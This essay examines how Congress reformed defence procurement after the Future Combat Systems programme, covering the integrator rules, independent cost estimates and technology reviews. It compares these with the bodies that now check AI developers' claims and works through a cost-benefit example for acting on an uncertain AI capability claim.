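In October 2006 Congress passed section 807 of the defence authorisation act for 2007, which barred a company acting as integrator for a major system from having any direct financial interest in developing or building the individual systems. The rule is now in the U.S. Code's *Contracts* section on integrators, which gives two exceptions. The company may build a system if the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that the Pentagon itself chose the company by competition and took steps to prevent a conflict of interest. It may also work as a lower-tier subcontractor if a subcontractor picked it through a process the company did not control.

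Neither exception seems to fit the two pieces of FCS software that Boeing made itself, since the Pentagon had not chosen Boeing by competition for either. Boeing could still have argued that the operating software was integration work, which the section allows. It never had to, because the rule covered only contracts signed after 31 December 2006, and the Army had settled its contract in March 2006.

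Section 802 of the 2008 act went further. Since 1 October 2010, the Pentagon may not award a new integrator contract for a major system to any company that was not already that system's integrator in January 2008. The conference report reproduced in Wifcon's *Lead Systems Integrators* shows that the House had wanted to ban all new integrator contracts starting a year later. The compromise moved the date forward but exempted existing integrators.

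For those companies, Congress added an immediate limit. The Pentagon could give them a new contract only while the system was still in its first small production batches, unless the Secretary of Defense explained in writing why there was no practical alternative and how the department would phase the integrator out. In October 2008 Congress specified that any change to the FCS contract for full-rate production would count as a new contract. Otherwise, Boeing might have moved from development into full production by amendment. The Army had already chosen Boeing for early production, and Grasso (2009), in *Defense Acquisition*, quotes Francis of GAO telling Congress that by doing so the Army "effectively ceded a key point of leverage it had held".

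These laws cover less than they seem to. Under one definition, an integrator is a prime contractor that the Pentagon does not expect to do a "substantial portion" of the work itself, so a company that builds most of a system counts as an ordinary prime contractor and falls outside the rules. When a commenter asked what "substantial" meant, the Pentagon answered in the Federal Register (2009) that its contracting officers would decide, considering the value and importance of the work. It also conceded that the rules would apply to few contractors, and only for a limited time. A company that advises the government on a system it also builds can therefore still have a conflict of interest. In 2009 Congress told the Pentagon to tighten its general rules on such conflicts in major programmes.

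The limit on financial interests was still in force in 2026. DFARS's *Policy* applies it in a version of the Pentagon's procurement rules effective on 7 May, and a copy of the U.S. Code updated in March contains it. The limit therefore survived the defence act of December 2025, which concentrated on getting equipment to soldiers quickly, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. The evidence for the ban on new integrators is slightly older, an official text from August 2025.

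Congress also changed who checks the costs. The *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009*, signed about six weeks after Robert Gates announced the end of the FCS vehicles, created a Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. The Senate confirms the director, who can advise the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. For the largest programmes, the director's office makes its own cost estimate before development begins and again before production. The office has a right to see the armed services' records, including classified and proprietary ones.

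The act also required officials to state their confidence in each estimate and to justify any confidence level below 80 per cent. An estimate at 80 per cent confidence should have a one-in-five chance of being too low. The British guidance told rail planners to add 57 per cent to their estimates for the same level of risk. Congress later replaced the confidence requirement with a general duty to discuss cost risks, but kept the independent estimates.

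FCS had an independent cost estimate, but the Pentagon let the Army use its own lower one. The 2009 act improved matters by making the director's agreement part of the certification a programme needs before development. But the act's section on cost estimates only lets the director take part in arguments over a service's estimate and comment on its faults. It does not require the Pentagon to budget for the higher estimate.

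### Why the reviews of FCS did not stop it

According to RAND, an Army research office also assembled teams of outside reviewers from government research bodies and industry. These senior people graded the readiness of each critical technology from 1 to 9, where 6 means that engineers have demonstrated it in a relevant environment. In 2003 only 7 of the 31 critical technologies had reached the required level 6, an even lower share than the 40 per cent that GAO counted as nearing maturity. The Pentagon's research director accepted the assessment "with caution" and asked for plans to reduce the risk in the other 24.

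The reviewers had therefore found the problem before the main development phase began, but the programme went ahead. In October 2004 a second review reported no "show-stoppers", although the team rated only 13 of the more than 50 technologies then on the list at level 6.

Programme officials later told RAND that review teams too often lacked expertise, objectivity or the standing to influence the programme. Many members had worked on FCS or had other ties to it. Experts without such ties may be hard to find for a programme as large as FCS, because most people who understand the technology have probably worked for the Army or its contractors. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found the same weaknesses in other programmes and recommended a mix of reviewers from government, universities and industry.

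Even an independent expert would have had to rely on data from the integrator and the programme office. People involved also told RAND that it was sometimes unclear what evidence a technology needed for a given grade. This ambiguity gave the integrator's choice of data more influence over the result.

The reviews still had some value. In 2009 the outside teams put eight technologies at level 5 that the programme's own manager had put at level 6 the year before. In 2004 they gave level 6 to the active protection system, which was meant to stop incoming rockets and missiles, but a year later they cut the grade to 4.5 because the programme had picked a newer and less developed design. A grade applies only to the version the reviewers saw, as the AI Security Institute found when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos.

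The readiness scale was also the wrong measure for a programme like FCS because it grades one technology at a time, while the argument for replacing armour with information depended on all of them working together. By 2009, 36 of the 44 remaining technologies had reached level 6, but the Army still could not show that the network would protect a brigade. RAND recommended adding a second scale for how well the parts of a system fit together.

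Some of the missing information was inside the government. FCS depended on radios and a communications network from two separate programmes. For several years the managers of those programmes restricted their engineers from talking to FCS engineers, because they did not want reports of technical trouble to spread. The FCS team also had its own evidence of trouble. In 2006 it analysed 551 performance goals and judged about a fifth to be beyond existing technology.

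The Army needed people who could understand such warnings and act on them. RAND concluded that the Army had too few analysts and that senior leaders did not readily listen to them. The office of the Secretary of Defense, which could have overruled the Army, did not oversee the programme adequately until late in its course. Grasso adds that most senior officers changed posts every three years, so an officer who accepted a contractor's claim could easily have left before anyone tested it.

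In section 802 Congress told the Pentagon to build a workforce able to do the integrators' job, which was probably the most important part of the law. Banning an adviser with a stake in the outcome does little good if the buyer still can't judge the work, as the Coast Guard found when it took over Deepwater with almost a fifth of its posts empty.

### Who can inspect AI developers

According to Grasso, Deepwater's critics complained that the integrator certified its own work. Philip Teel of Northrop Grumman denied this, except in some foreign contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI openly certify their own work, but several outside bodies now check some of their claims, or soon will.

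| Who checks | What they can inspect | On whose terms | Present ability or procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Released models, and unreleased ones that developers supply | The institute designs the tests; the developer grants early access | Ability |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same | Voluntary agreements with developers | Ability |
| METR | The same, and some internal information | The developer grants early access | Ability |
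| Embedded evaluators, pledged September 2026 | Potentially work inside the company before release | The developer's, unless a contract limits it | Potentially both |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Internal controls | A voluntary promise | Mainly procedures |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compliance with safety duties | State law | Mainly procedures |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself | EU law, with fines | Both |

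No British law requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute an unreleased model, so the developer chooses which version the institute sees and when.

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work and doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them behind American ones. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so the centre had some interest in that result, and an official should compare the result with tests from elsewhere.

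METR sells no AI models, but it depends on the developers' cooperation. To its credit, it disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers of any such report should still ask whether the developer could have blocked it, because if so, the absence of bad news is weak evidence.

Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of testing the wrong version of a model. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could see a model while it is still in training and check figures that outsiders cannot reproduce, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research.

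They would also be in the position that compromised some of the FCS reviewers. Someone who works beside a company's engineers for a year, and may want a job there afterwards, has the kind of ties to the programme that RAND's interviewees complained about. The pledge is worth much more if an outside body pays and rotates the evaluators and they can publish without the company's approval.

Auditors and testers usually check different things. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests its policy requires and whether the right people saw the results,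 but the company can pass the audit even if its tests are too easy.

Illinois's audits will have the force of law, but they will have a similar weakness if they compare a company's conduct with a safety framework that the company wrote. Procedures still matter to a buyer because a company that follows its own rules is less likely to leave a bad result out of a system card, and an auditor with access to the records could catch an omission.

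The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce developers' duties under the Act with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the Army's authority over Boeing, these powers depend on staff, so the Commission will need engineers who can design a hard test and recognise a misleading result.

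None of these bodies can verify a forecast. A tester can show that a model breaks into a certain network today, and an auditor can show that a company recorded its past measurements correctly, but neither can show that a model will do weeks of work alone in 2027. They could check the data behind a developer's trend line, or make the developer state in advance the date, the measure and who will judge the result. The Pentagon's cost director can't verify a forecast either, because an independent estimate is itself a forecast. The estimate still helps because the person who made it doesn't gain if the programme goes ahead.

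### Acting on a claim that is probably false

An official often has to act before any check is complete. Suppose a developer says its new model can break into networks like hers, and after discounting the claim she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is true. If it is true and she has done nothing, she would lose $100 million. She could spend $5 million to repair known flaws faster and keep backups offline, which would avert $80 million of the loss, or $60 million to replace the whole network, which would avert $95 million.

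| Choice | Cost now | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Replace the network | 60 | 0.5 | 60.5 |

Preparing costs 5 and saves 8 on average (10 per cent of 80), so it is worth doing. Replacing the network costs 60 and saves 9.5 on average, so it is not. She should therefore pay to prepare, even though she thinks the claim is nine times as likely to be false as true.

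Preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 6.25 per cent, because 6.25 per cent of 80 is 5. So the discount matters only if it changes which side of that threshold the official's belief falls on. If she begins at 6 per cent, she would not prepare. If she then hears a vendor's claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, as in the earlier example, her belief rises to about 9 per cent and she should prepare. If she dismisses the claim, she stays at 6 per cent and remains exposed.

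Replacing the network is a bad choice however likely the claim is to be true. Even if she were certain of it, preparing would cost her 25 in total and replacement 65. An official who believes a vendor completely can still refuse the expensive programme if a cheap measure would prevent most of the loss.

The vendor may also have an interest in the other figures in the calculation. A company that both warns of the danger and sells the protection has a reason to exaggerate the 80. At a 10 per cent chance, the preparation has to avert a loss of more than 50 to be worth 5. An official who thinks the true figure may be only half the vendor's should find another supplier or choose measures that would be useful anyway, such as offline backups.

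She can also buy a test. Suppose it costs 1 and gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A pass would raise her belief from 10 to 50 per cent, and a fail would lower it to about 1 per cent. If she prepares only after a pass, her expected total is about 4.7 including the test, compared with 7 for preparing at once.

That assumes the attack comes after the result. If the claim is true and there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the attack comes first, she does better to prepare immediately. In the Mythos case, the AI Security Institute published its first results within weeks, so waiting was reasonable for an organisation that could not be attacked sooner, though few could be sure of that.

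### Whether this would have justified FCS

A supporter of FCS could have used the same arithmetic to argue that, even if the light, networked brigade had only a 10 per cent chance of working, the gain in a future war would be so large that the Army had to try. This objection has some force, because large enough stakes can make the full programme look right at a 10 per cent chance. If the loss in the example were 4,000 instead of 100, and each measure averted the same share of it, replacing the network would cost 80 in total and preparing would cost 85.

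The official could also prepare now, buy the test, and replace the network only if the model passes. Her expected total would be about 43, a little over half the cost of replacing the network at once, because she would usually avoid spending 60 on a danger that didn't exist. The larger the programme, the more she saves by testing first, provided the result arrives in time.

The Army began the main development phase of FCS with most of the critical technologies immature, and it chose Boeing for early production before it had demonstrated the whole system. RAND advised developing new technology in research programmes, with early and realistic field experiments, and keeping it out of the main development phase. Congress eventually imposed a review that could stop FCS, but scheduled it for 2009, after an early check of the design and six years into the programme.

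The supporter can reply that nobody could test such a network without building most of it. That is partly right, since the readiness grades for separate parts gave little information about the whole. But the Army could have tried the idea on a unit smaller than a brigade. RAND suggested designing for one, mainly because the requirements for a whole brigade were too complicated to write. A smaller unit would also have been a cheaper way to find out whether information could replace armour.

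Buying in stages can make a programme harder to end, because each stage looks cheap compared with what the buyer has already spent, and the people running the programme have more to lose each time. The buyer should decide before a test what result would end the programme, and let someone who doesn't depend on the programme make the decision to end it. The Pentagon's 2003 rule requiring mature technologies did not stop FCS, and the board in the Pentagon's AI strategy can now waive some testing requirements.
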